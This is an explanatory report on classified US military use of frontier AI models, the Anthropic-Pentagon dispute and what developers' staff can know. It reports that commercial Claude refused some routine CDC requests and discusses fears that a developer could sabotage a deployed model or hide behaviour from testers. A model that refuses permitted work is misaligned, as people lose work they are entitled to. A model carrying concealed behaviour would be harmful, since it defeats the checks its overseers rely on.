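# Classified national security use of frontier AI models and the limits of what employees can know

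## What is a classified deployment of an AI model?

A classified deployment is the installation of an AI model on a government computer network that carries official secrets and is separate from the public internet. In the United States the main customer is the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since 2025 has also called itself the Department of War). Its suppliers have included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX). All four are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies to put AI on its classified networks.

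Suppose an analyst at a military command uses Maven, a system from the contractor Palantir that combines intelligence and battlefield data on one screen. She types a question about some intercepted messages, and a commercial AI model answers it. At the start of 2026, that model would have been Claude. Then the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over contract terms and moved Maven to other suppliers. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the military had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Claude, and Maven's users were trying newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The 90% figure comes from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, who led its side of the dispute.

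Suppose an engineer in San Francisco helped train the model that answered the analyst, but has no security clearance. Nobody is allowed to tell her what the analyst asked, and she may never learn that there was a question.

### Who may see a secret

The US system has three levels of classification. The executive order *Classified National Security Information* (Obama, 2009) defines them by the harm to national security that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause. Leaking Confidential information could be expected to cause damage, Secret information serious damage, and Top Secret information "exceptionally grave damage". For example, the performance figures of a munition might be Confidential, the plan for a particular operation Secret, and the workings of a code-breaking system Top Secret.

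To classify information, an official with classification authority must be able to identify or describe the damage its disclosure could do to national security. The information must also fall under one of eight headings, which include military plans, weapons systems and intelligence methods, and the government must own it, control it or have had it produced. An ordinary commercial model would seem to fail that last condition, since a private company made it for any paying customer. The analyst's question about intercepted messages plainly meets it. The engineer may therefore know the model thoroughly without knowing how the analyst uses it.

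A clearance is the government's finding that it can trust a person with classified information up to a given level. Someone with a Secret clearance may not open a Top Secret file. Even at their own level, people may see only what they have a need to know, meaning information that an official task requires. Whoever holds the information must check both clearance and need to know before sharing it. A cleared OpenAI engineer who repairs the model's servers could not read the analyst's questions out of curiosity, or ask a cleared colleague what another command does with the same system.

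Access to some classified information is restricted beyond its classification level. Intelligence agencies sort material about their sources and methods into compartments, each with its own list of approved people, so an analyst who reads satellite intelligence may have no access to reports from a human agent even though both are Top Secret. Special access programmes similarly restrict information about particular projects, often weapons, and the existence of some programmes is itself secret. The US Air Force first flew the F-117 stealth aircraft in 1981 and did not acknowledge it until 1988.

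To take on classified projects, a company also needs a facility clearance, which is the government's finding that the company as a whole may hold or use classified information. Anthropic received one at the Top Secret level after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon. An employee of a cleared company still needs a personal clearance and a reason to see the material, and most of the workforce at a frontier developer has neither.

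### Classified networks and Impact Levels

The Pentagon assigns cloud computing services Impact Levels based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold and the harm that would follow if the data leaked or the service failed. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's computing, defines these levels in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). Level 2 covers material fit for public release and other low-risk data. Levels 4 and 5 cover unclassified information that still needs protection. Level 6 is the first level that covers classified information, up to Secret.

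A Level 6 cloud service must run entirely on dedicated infrastructure, separate from the provider's other equipment, though DISA expects it to be an exact or close copy of the commercial version. Users reach it mainly through SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for Secret communications. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* adds that the machines must be in buildings approved for classified processing, and that storage, processing and management all happen inside a closed environment connected only to SIPRNet. A developer's employee cannot log in from the main office to check on the model.

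Level 7 is a looser term. DISA's guide does not define it because the guide excludes missions above Secret. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, and in practice it means cloud environments for Top Secret and similarly sensitive work. The May 2026 agreements cover both Levels 6 and 7.

A company can sign an agreement before its model is in use. Up to the Secret level, DISA first assesses the cloud service and grants a provisional authorisation. An official responsible for the mission must then accept the remaining risk and grant authority to operate. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* reported that it was unclear whether all the companies had full authorisation when the Pentagon announced its eight agreements, and that Pentagon spokespeople did not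 answer the outlet's questions. An employee who read the press release would have learned that her company had a deal, but not whether anyone was using its model.

The best-known military AI service, the Pentagon's general-purpose platform GenAI.mil, is unclassified. It runs at Level 5, and more than 1.3 million personnel used it in its first five months. Published figures on military use of AI mostly cover this unclassified work and include very little about use on SIPRNet or more highly classified networks.

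### How a model gets there

An AI model can be deployed for classified work through a government cloud, which is a set of data centres that a cloud company, or a contractor working with one, runs only for government agencies. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a Secret Region approved at Level 6. Claude entered classified work in a similar way in November 2024, when Palantir offered it inside its own Level 6 environment, with AWS supporting the infrastructure. Anthropic only trained and provided the model, while Palantir and AWS ran the software and machines, and government analysts asked the questions.

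OpenAI describes a different arrangement on the same kind of infrastructure. It wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its classified deployment is cloud-only and that it runs the safety stack itself, meaning the filters, classifiers and monitoring around the model. It also promised that cleared engineers and safety researchers would be "in the loop". If the system works as described, some people at OpenAI can see at least part of what the model is doing. An employee who knows only that a model runs in a government cloud can therefore infer little about what her company can see, because that depends on who operates the safety stack.

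The customer can also supply the hardware. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer the laboratory had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Researchers across the nuclear security laboratories share the machine. Any OpenAI employee could learn from the announcement the model, the computer, its chips and the broad purpose (national security research), but not what the researchers ask the model.

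An air-gapped deployment is a copy of the model on machines with no connection back to its developer. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* describes both a connected and an air-gapped version of that product. In the connected version, Google manages hardware in the customer's data centre. The air-gapped version is fully cut off. Google Cloud offers its Gemini models on Distributed Cloud and describes the air-gapped product as authorised for US Secret and Top Secret missions. A vice-president at Google's public sector business announced its Level 6 authorisation in May 2025 (Palmer, 2025). Usage logs and error reports stay on the air-gapped machines unless someone with the authority to remove them carries them out.

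The three routes overlap. A Level 6 cloud is already closed off from the internet, and a supercomputer on a classified network may also be air-gapped. The important questions for an employee are whether any information about use returns to the developer and which of her colleagues are allowed to see it.

### Three reasons for not knowing

An engineer in San Francisco may not know what an analyst asked the model for any of three reasons, each of which calls for a different remedy: the law forbids anyone to tell her, her company chooses to keep it confidential, or her company doesn't know either.

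Secrecy law covers the question put to the model, the answer and the operation they served. An OpenAI employee with clearance who sees them may not share them with an uncleared colleague, and the chief executive cannot give him permission. But Obama's executive order on classification bars officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment, and where there is significant doubt about the need to classify information, it should stay unclassified. Under the same order, individually unclassified facts can become classified as a collection if together they reveal something new. A developer could safely mention a single government customer but unintentionally disclose classified information by publishing a full table of customers, sites and tasks.

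Companies keep a good deal of unclassified information confidential, and contract terms are the clearest example. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept had to sue the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act to get them. OpenAI had published several clauses of its classified agreement on its website the day after signing, so at least those clauses could be made public. But the company did not provide the full contract when reporters asked for it, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). In the version the Pentagon released, one section on models for national security work is entirely blacked out.

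US agencies may withhold text because it is classified or because it contains a company's trade secrets, and a blacked-out paragraph does not show which reason applies. The "controlled unclassified information" of Levels 4 and 5 is not classified, but a law, regulation or government-wide policy still protects it, so a company holding it for the Pentagon is not free to post it on the staff intranet. The government can be as reticent as any company. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the eight agreements except that they allow "lawful operational use". She asked for the full contract language, in unclassified form as far as practicable.

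Sometimes nobody at the company can see how its model is being used. The California court treated it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts to Claude. The government version, Claude Gov, records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. Its ban on certain uses was purely contractual, and it had no technical means to enforce the ban and no direct way to observe whether it was followed. In April 2026, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into a model and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon deploys it, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026).

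Anthropic had a reason to stress that it had no visibility into its deployed models, since the Pentagon was accusing it of being able to sabotage them. But the government had every reason to prove the opposite and offered no evidence, which makes the finding fairly solid. OpenAI, by contrast, claimed that its set-up would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines, but only the company's word supports this. OpenAI also had an interest in making the claim, because it was defending a new and unpopular contract.

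More than one of these reasons can apply at once. Even if Anthropic began to receive prompts from a classified network, secrecy law would stop most of its staff from reading them. A company can choose to lift its own confidentiality, at least where it owes no duty to the government, but it cannot waive secrecy law. Under existing rules, someone with a clearance and a need to know would have to review the prompts on the employees' behalf. Where the company itself sees nothing, staff would learn nothing from its promise to share what it knows until the contract or the technical design changes.

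### What employees would do with the knowledge

An employee who objects to some use of her work can refuse to contribute, resign, or report it to someone with the power to act, but she has to know about the use first. If she doesn't, she can only object in advance to a whole category of uses. More than 600 Google employees did this in 2026, when they urged their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work, but Google made a deal anyway. The employees feared uses that would be "inhumane or extremely harmful", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*.

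Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that no vendor would hold a veto over the Pentagon, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. That is a good argument against letting suppliers' engineers approve operations, but a weaker one against letting them know enough to decide whether to keep building the product, because resigning does not overrule a commander. After the Google letter, a Google spokesperson repeated the company's commitment to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. An uncleared Google employee cannot check whether that view is followed on a classified network.

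## Which AI companies do classified work, and on what terms?

As of December 2026, three frontier model developers, OpenAI, Google and xAI, have agreements to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic supplied those networks before any of them but has lost that role. The public knows most about Anthropic's terms, because the company went to court over them, and least about xAI's.

### From prototypes to classified networks

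In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", according to contract papers Biddle obtained. Possible applications ranged from logistics to intelligence and combat. The Pentagon negotiated further agreements with each company to put the results on classified networks.

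The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers, in March 2025 through other companies' platforms. When the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil that December, Anthropic was the only one of its model suppliers also involved in the Pentagon's classified work, through Palantir, DefenseScoop reported. Anthropic's restrictions therefore applied to the military indirectly, through a usage policy that Palantir and other platform partners had accepted. That policy was looser than the commercial one. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but that it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

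xAI reached a classified agreement in February 2026. OpenAI finalised its own on 27 February, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI explained that it had previously held back from a classified contract because its safeguards were not ready. (Los Alamos was already running o3 on its classified supercomputer, but that laboratory belongs to the Department of Energy.) Google followed on 27 April.

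The eight companies the Pentagon named on 1 May were SpaceX (xAI's owner), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly supply the computing infrastructure that other companies' models run on. Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said the department also wanted open models, which a customer can download and run itself, so that it would never again depend on one supplier. A developer has even less control over an open model than over a closed one, because the customer has its own copy.

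Less is public about the intelligence agencies. The California court did not name which agencies had used Claude. It did mention news reports from April 2026 that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had begun deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic a security risk weeks before the reported deployment.

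According to OpenAI, by contrast, the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, "like the NSA", would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This excludes certain agencies but does not rule out intelligence work. OpenAI's contract has a clause on "intelligence activities", and an analyst who uses Maven at a military command does intelligence work without belonging to the NSA.

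### What the released documents show

Besides the sale of software, all four of the 2025 agreements include a section on sharing information between the Pentagon and the companies. The Pentagon may give the companies test data drawn from military uses, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief officials on how their models perform and what they expect future models to do. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how US adversaries use AI and to run seminars on responsible AI. Some of the companies' briefings were to be classified.

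All four companies also agreed to send engineers and policy experts to tabletop exercises, where participants talk through a simulated crisis and decide how they would respond. The contracts schedule these exercises, but the papers do not show how many took place. A policy expert who spends a day playing out a conflict with Pentagon planners learns a lot about what the military wants from the model, even if she never sees a real prompt. Other employees at her company may not know that the exercise happened.

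The companies also promised to forecast risks from their own upcoming models so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Biddle that this is a conflict of interest and that independent assessments would serve the public better. She has a point, although a developer knows its unreleased models better than any outsider. The Pentagon could use the forecasts and still pay someone else to check them.

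OpenAI's amendment of 27 February brings its engineers closer to operations. They will work inside military organisations to help install and use the system, and the Pentagon can send them to "warfighting support settings". These include the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region such as the Middle East or for a function such as cyber operations.

The Pentagon blacked out the descriptions of products it had added to the contracts after July 2025, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also blacked out an entire section of the OpenAI amendment headed "System Oversight". Judging by its heading, the section probably sets out who oversees the system, which is what an employee would most want to read. The released xAI and Google papers contain no such section, but the Pentagon had not yet handed over those companies' classified-network agreements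 when Biddle's article appeared, and those may include one. Two of the OpenAI documents included a provision for a model that would rarely refuse military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such provision.

### How an "any lawful use" clause works

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a model for any purpose the law permits, even if the supplier's own rules ban it. The only remaining limits are those the government already has to obey under the Constitution, statutes, executive orders and the Pentagon's own directives.

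In practice, the Pentagon's lawyers decide first whether a use is lawful. A supplier that disagrees can't rely on the contract unless it negotiated a more specific clause. If Congress repeals a restriction or the Pentagon relaxes one of its directives, the military can immediately put the model to new uses without amending the contract.

Surveillance is one reason a company might want more protection than this. The Pentagon can already lawfully collect a great deal about Americans, from social media posts to concealed carry permits, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Until recently, most people were protected because reading it all took too much work. A model that can read millions of records and combine them into profiles removes that protection without any official having to break a law. Amodei made this argument to the Pentagon, writing that AI changes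 what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

The Pentagon argues that elected officials and the law should set the military's limits, and that a software company should not add its own. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the department as saying that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Few people would want an aircraft manufacturer to choose which targets its planes may strike. Amodei replied that his two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". He also argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal autonomous weapons, and a manufacturer can warn about its product's limits without trying to command the military.

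The reliability argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance, because the deeper objection to mass surveillance is that a model could do it well, and better engineering would not remove that objection. Anthropic did warn, however, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

### Three sets of terms

The table compares the terms Anthropic sought, the clauses OpenAI published and the terms the press reported for Google. The only public term for xAI is the "lawful operational use" that the Pentagon announced for all eight companies in May.

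| | Anthropic (sought) | OpenAI (published) | Google (reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" | "Lawful operational use" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | "Should not" happen; not binding |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires human control | "Should not" happen without human oversight; not binding |
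| Filters | Not the main dispute | OpenAI keeps control | Google adjusts them on request |
| If the company objects | It can hold the Pentagon to the two exceptions | It can end the contract for a breach | No veto |

If the Pentagon does something a contract says it "shall not" do, it has broken the agreement and the supplier may have a remedy, but doing something it "should not" do is not a breach. On the reported terms, Google also has no veto and must adjust its filters when the government asks, so it appears to have kept very little control over how the Pentagon uses its models.

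OpenAI's wording is firmer, but it has gaps. The contract as first published ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which could have allowed monitoring under some constraint. It also did not mention data that the government buys, although US agencies have bought phone-location records from commercial brokers without a warrant. OpenAI announced new language on 2 March after protests inside and outside the company, Scientific American reported. The new language bans anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including "deliberate" tracking of them with commercially acquired personal data.

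This was a substantial improvement, but the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still narrow the ban. If an analyst asked the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and it returned profiles of forty Americans who had once emailed him, the Pentagon could say it had not set out to monitor any of them. The exclusion of the NSA is not in either of the two new clauses OpenAI quoted. OpenAI reported it as something the Pentagon had affirmed, and readers cannot tell whether it is in the contract.

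OpenAI's contract forbids the model to direct weapons independently only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon could therefore narrow the ban by changing its own policy. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. The published text supports this in one place, where it specifies the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Elsewhere it refers to "applicable" directives, which a lawyer could easily read as whichever ones apply at the time. A clause that OpenAI has not published may settle the question.

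OpenAI's other protection is to supply the model only through the cloud. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. Cloud-only supply does make it harder to put the model inside a drone, but an officer could still use a cloud model to help pick the drone's target, a use that a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover anyway.

### Why the exact words matter so much

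The July 2025 deals were other transaction agreements, a kind of Pentagon contract outside the standard federal procurement rules. Congress created them to attract companies that would not accept those rules. An ordinary federal contract includes standard clauses on inspection, termination and disputes, and a statute lets the supplier take disputes to a specialist board or court. Very little of this applies automatically to an other transaction agreement, so the two sides have to write in the terms they want.

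That freedom could let a developer with enough bargaining power negotiate a right to suspend service immediately during a dispute, when a standard federal contract would usually require it to keep working. But a developer that wants to inspect logs, hear about new uses in advance or have a neutral person decide whether a use was lawful must get each of those rights written into the contract. OpenAI wrote that it could terminate its contract if the Pentagon violated the terms. The clauses it published do not specify how it would establish a violation, or who would decide if the Pentagon disagreed.

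Employees of an AI developer also know less about their company's contract than employees of an ordinary federal contractor do. Ordinary contracts use standard federal clauses that anyone can look up, so a contractor's staff know much of their company's contract without seeing it. An other transaction agreement is negotiated, so the AI developer's staff would need its actual text, and they have only a few published clauses and redacted pages.

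### The Anthropic dispute

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, an unclassified system, and the Pentagon told the company to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From December onwards, Amodei and Michael exchanged polite emails and draft clauses. By mid-February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing all four developers to accept "all lawful purposes" and was considering cutting Anthropic off, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

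Michael later gave two reasons for distrusting Anthropic. He said an Anthropic executive had questioned a military software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael did not point to anything the company had done to stop it. Michael also said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders told him the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. If he is right, the second point is more awkward for Anthropic, because granting exceptions by telephone would give it something close to a veto over operations, which a ban on a category of use does not.

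On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. These threats seem inconsistent, since one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other as indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

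The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence. OpenAI announced its classified deal within hours.

Congress designed the supply chain laws to protect government systems from sabotage. One of them defines supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted ..." a national security system. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two of these laws, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and a statute on the Pentagon's own purchases for national security systems. Challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the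 federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March.

Anthropic won in California. Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair process and misapplied the statute. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

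The government also changed its argument during the case. At first it warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. When Anthropic showed that it had no access to deployed models, the government argued instead that the company might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before use, and that the government had not explained in its record why those tests would not be enough. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

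On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under the 2018 law. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks that the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

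The courts applied different laws and also differed on how much to defer to the Pentagon. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model and found none. The D.C. Circuit majority left it to Hegseth to balance the risks of a new technology. The majority's technical worry is serious, because testers can miss behaviour that a developer has deliberately hidden. But it applies to every company that sells the Pentagon a closed model, so it cannot by itself justify singling out Anthropic. The remaining difference is that Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms and said so publicly.

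The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, argued in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. A developer that wanted new contract terms, such as permission to tell its staff more about military uses, would now have to consider how the Pentagon might respond if it refused to sign.

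### Where the migration and the lawsuits stand

The Pentagon took longer to remove Claude than it had planned. A memo of 5 March gave its offices 180 days, until the start of September. Claude was then in use in US operations against Iran, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to begin the transition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Biddle cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military had used Claude for "target identification" in the bombing. A US strike on the first day of the war killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in that strike, he said he did not know.

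Michael told reporters in September that the Pentagon had moved Maven to other models "months ago" and would finish moving the rest by the end of the month. In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in a story Prensa Libre carried as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, then said the same on CBS and added that the change had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, 2026). Palantir runs Maven, so Sankar is well placed to know, but he also has a commercial reason to say the switch went smoothly.

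Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

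For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. If Anthropic wins on rehearing, that ban would be lifted, but the Pentagon would not have to use Claude again. Even Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim, wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier.

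## How do government versions differ, and what can their makers see?

A government version is a model that its developer has trained, tuned or configured for government customers. The best documented is Anthropic's Claude Gov, which refuses fewer requests than the commercial Claude and has no filter that can block a request. Anthropic cannot see what military users ask it. OpenAI says it has a closer view of its own models on classified networks, but it has not published enough to show how close.

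### Claude Gov

Commercial chatbots refuse many requests that a military planner would consider routine. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make Claude usable for the agency. Government lawyers later raised the episode repeatedly in the supply chain case, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency thought Anthropic had set the limits maliciously or even carelessly.

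Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, when national security agencies were already using it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, the models refuse less when handling classified material and are better at understanding intelligence and defence documents, working in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpreting cybersecurity data. The announcement does not name the languages or quantify the improvements. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reported that the models could run in Top Secret environments.

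Government versions handle classified text differently from public ones. If a member of the public pastes in a page stamped "SECRET", it may well be a leak, and a cautious model might decline to discuss it, but for an intelligence analyst the same page is an ordinary working document.

Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in its lawsuit against the government, adds military operations and threat analysis to the subjects on which Claude Gov is less prone to refuse. It also describes a "custom fine-tuned version" of Claude for classified networks. Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples, so the model itself differs, not only the instructions it receives.

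The court described three layers of protection in the commercial Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes step in, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. For Claude Gov, Anthropic adjusted the training, relaxed the policy, and reduced the safeguards to a monitor that cannot stop a prompt or change an answer. Anthropic cannot read the monitor's risk scores.

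Developers usually publish a system card, a report on safety tests, with each major commercial model. Anthropic announced Claude Gov without test results, saying only that the models underwent "the same rigorous safety testing" as its others. The system card for a commercial Claude is a poor substitute because it reports how often the model refuses dangerous requests, and refusal behavior is one of the things Anthropic changed in Claude Gov.

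The Pentagon and its cloud providers run their own tests of each new Claude model. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests and only responds to feedback, so it may not have the full results.

Anthropic told the court that it had never trained or tested Claude, including Claude Gov, for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. That was reasonable, since its terms prohibited this use. But if the Pentagon had broken the prohibition, Anthropic would have had no way to notice and no test results showing how the model was likely to behave.

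### Government models from Google, xAI and OpenAI

Google sells Gemini for Government and xAI sells Grok for Government, but much less is public about how these differ from the commercial models. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports that Google added eight ready-made Gemini agents to the unclassified GenAI.mil in March 2026, for jobs such as summarising meeting notes and building budgets. These agents show little about what Gemini does on a classified network.

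In September 2026, Vincent reported that "government-tuned" models had recently come online on GenAI.mil. Vincent did not specify what the tuning changed. The developers may have retrained the models to refuse less, or only given them instructions suited to military work. On the classified side, Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both.

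Some differences come from the software around a model. One US official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil users could not connect other programs to the model or use it inside an email inbox. An employee who knew only that the Pentagon had a "government version" could not tell whether it was more permissive than the public model or just less convenient.

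OpenAI's contract papers call its government models "OpenAI Mission Models". They also contain the only public description of what the Pentagon wanted from the models, but OpenAI disputes that it agreed to that description.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon released papers to The Intercept in the news outlet's Freedom of Information lawsuit, including an updated version of OpenAI's July 2025 agreement, numbered P00003. Under it, OpenAI was to deliver "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". The agreement defines Mission Models as versions of OpenAI's technology that are built for national security work and "have minimal refusal rates". It does not explain what the problem sets are or which requests the models should stop refusing.

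OpenAI and the government both signed a separate document on 6 February 2026, which indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003. If this document refers to the released text, OpenAI accepted the phrase. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft.

When The Intercept asked whether the text was final, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to Michael, suggested that the document might be a draft but said he was unsure what it was or why the Pentagon had released it. He promised a full explanation, then stopped answering.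 Days later the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". He said the Pentagon proposed the phrase in an early draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon's spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

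Bliss's denial is narrower than Evans's. It would be true even if OpenAI had signed a document containing the phrase on 6 February and the two sides had removed it three weeks later. Evans's statement rules that out. Evans's account is plausible, since customers often propose terms that suppliers strike out, but it doesn't explain the document signed on 6 February. The Pentagon could settle the question by releasing the text that goes with that signature.

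Neither side's statements describe the actual model. The version OpenAI signed on 27 February still has a section headed "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", but the Pentagon blacked out everything under the heading. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse.

Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably means "little or no safeguards". This may be an overstatement, because a developer can train a model to accept almost any military request and still run separate filters that catch a few forbidden ones. OpenAI wrote that it would not give the Pentagon "guardrails off" models or ones without safety training. It could keep that promise and still provide a model that refuses very little. Claude Gov refuses less by design, and Anthropic says it went through full safety testing.

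### What the developer can see on each route

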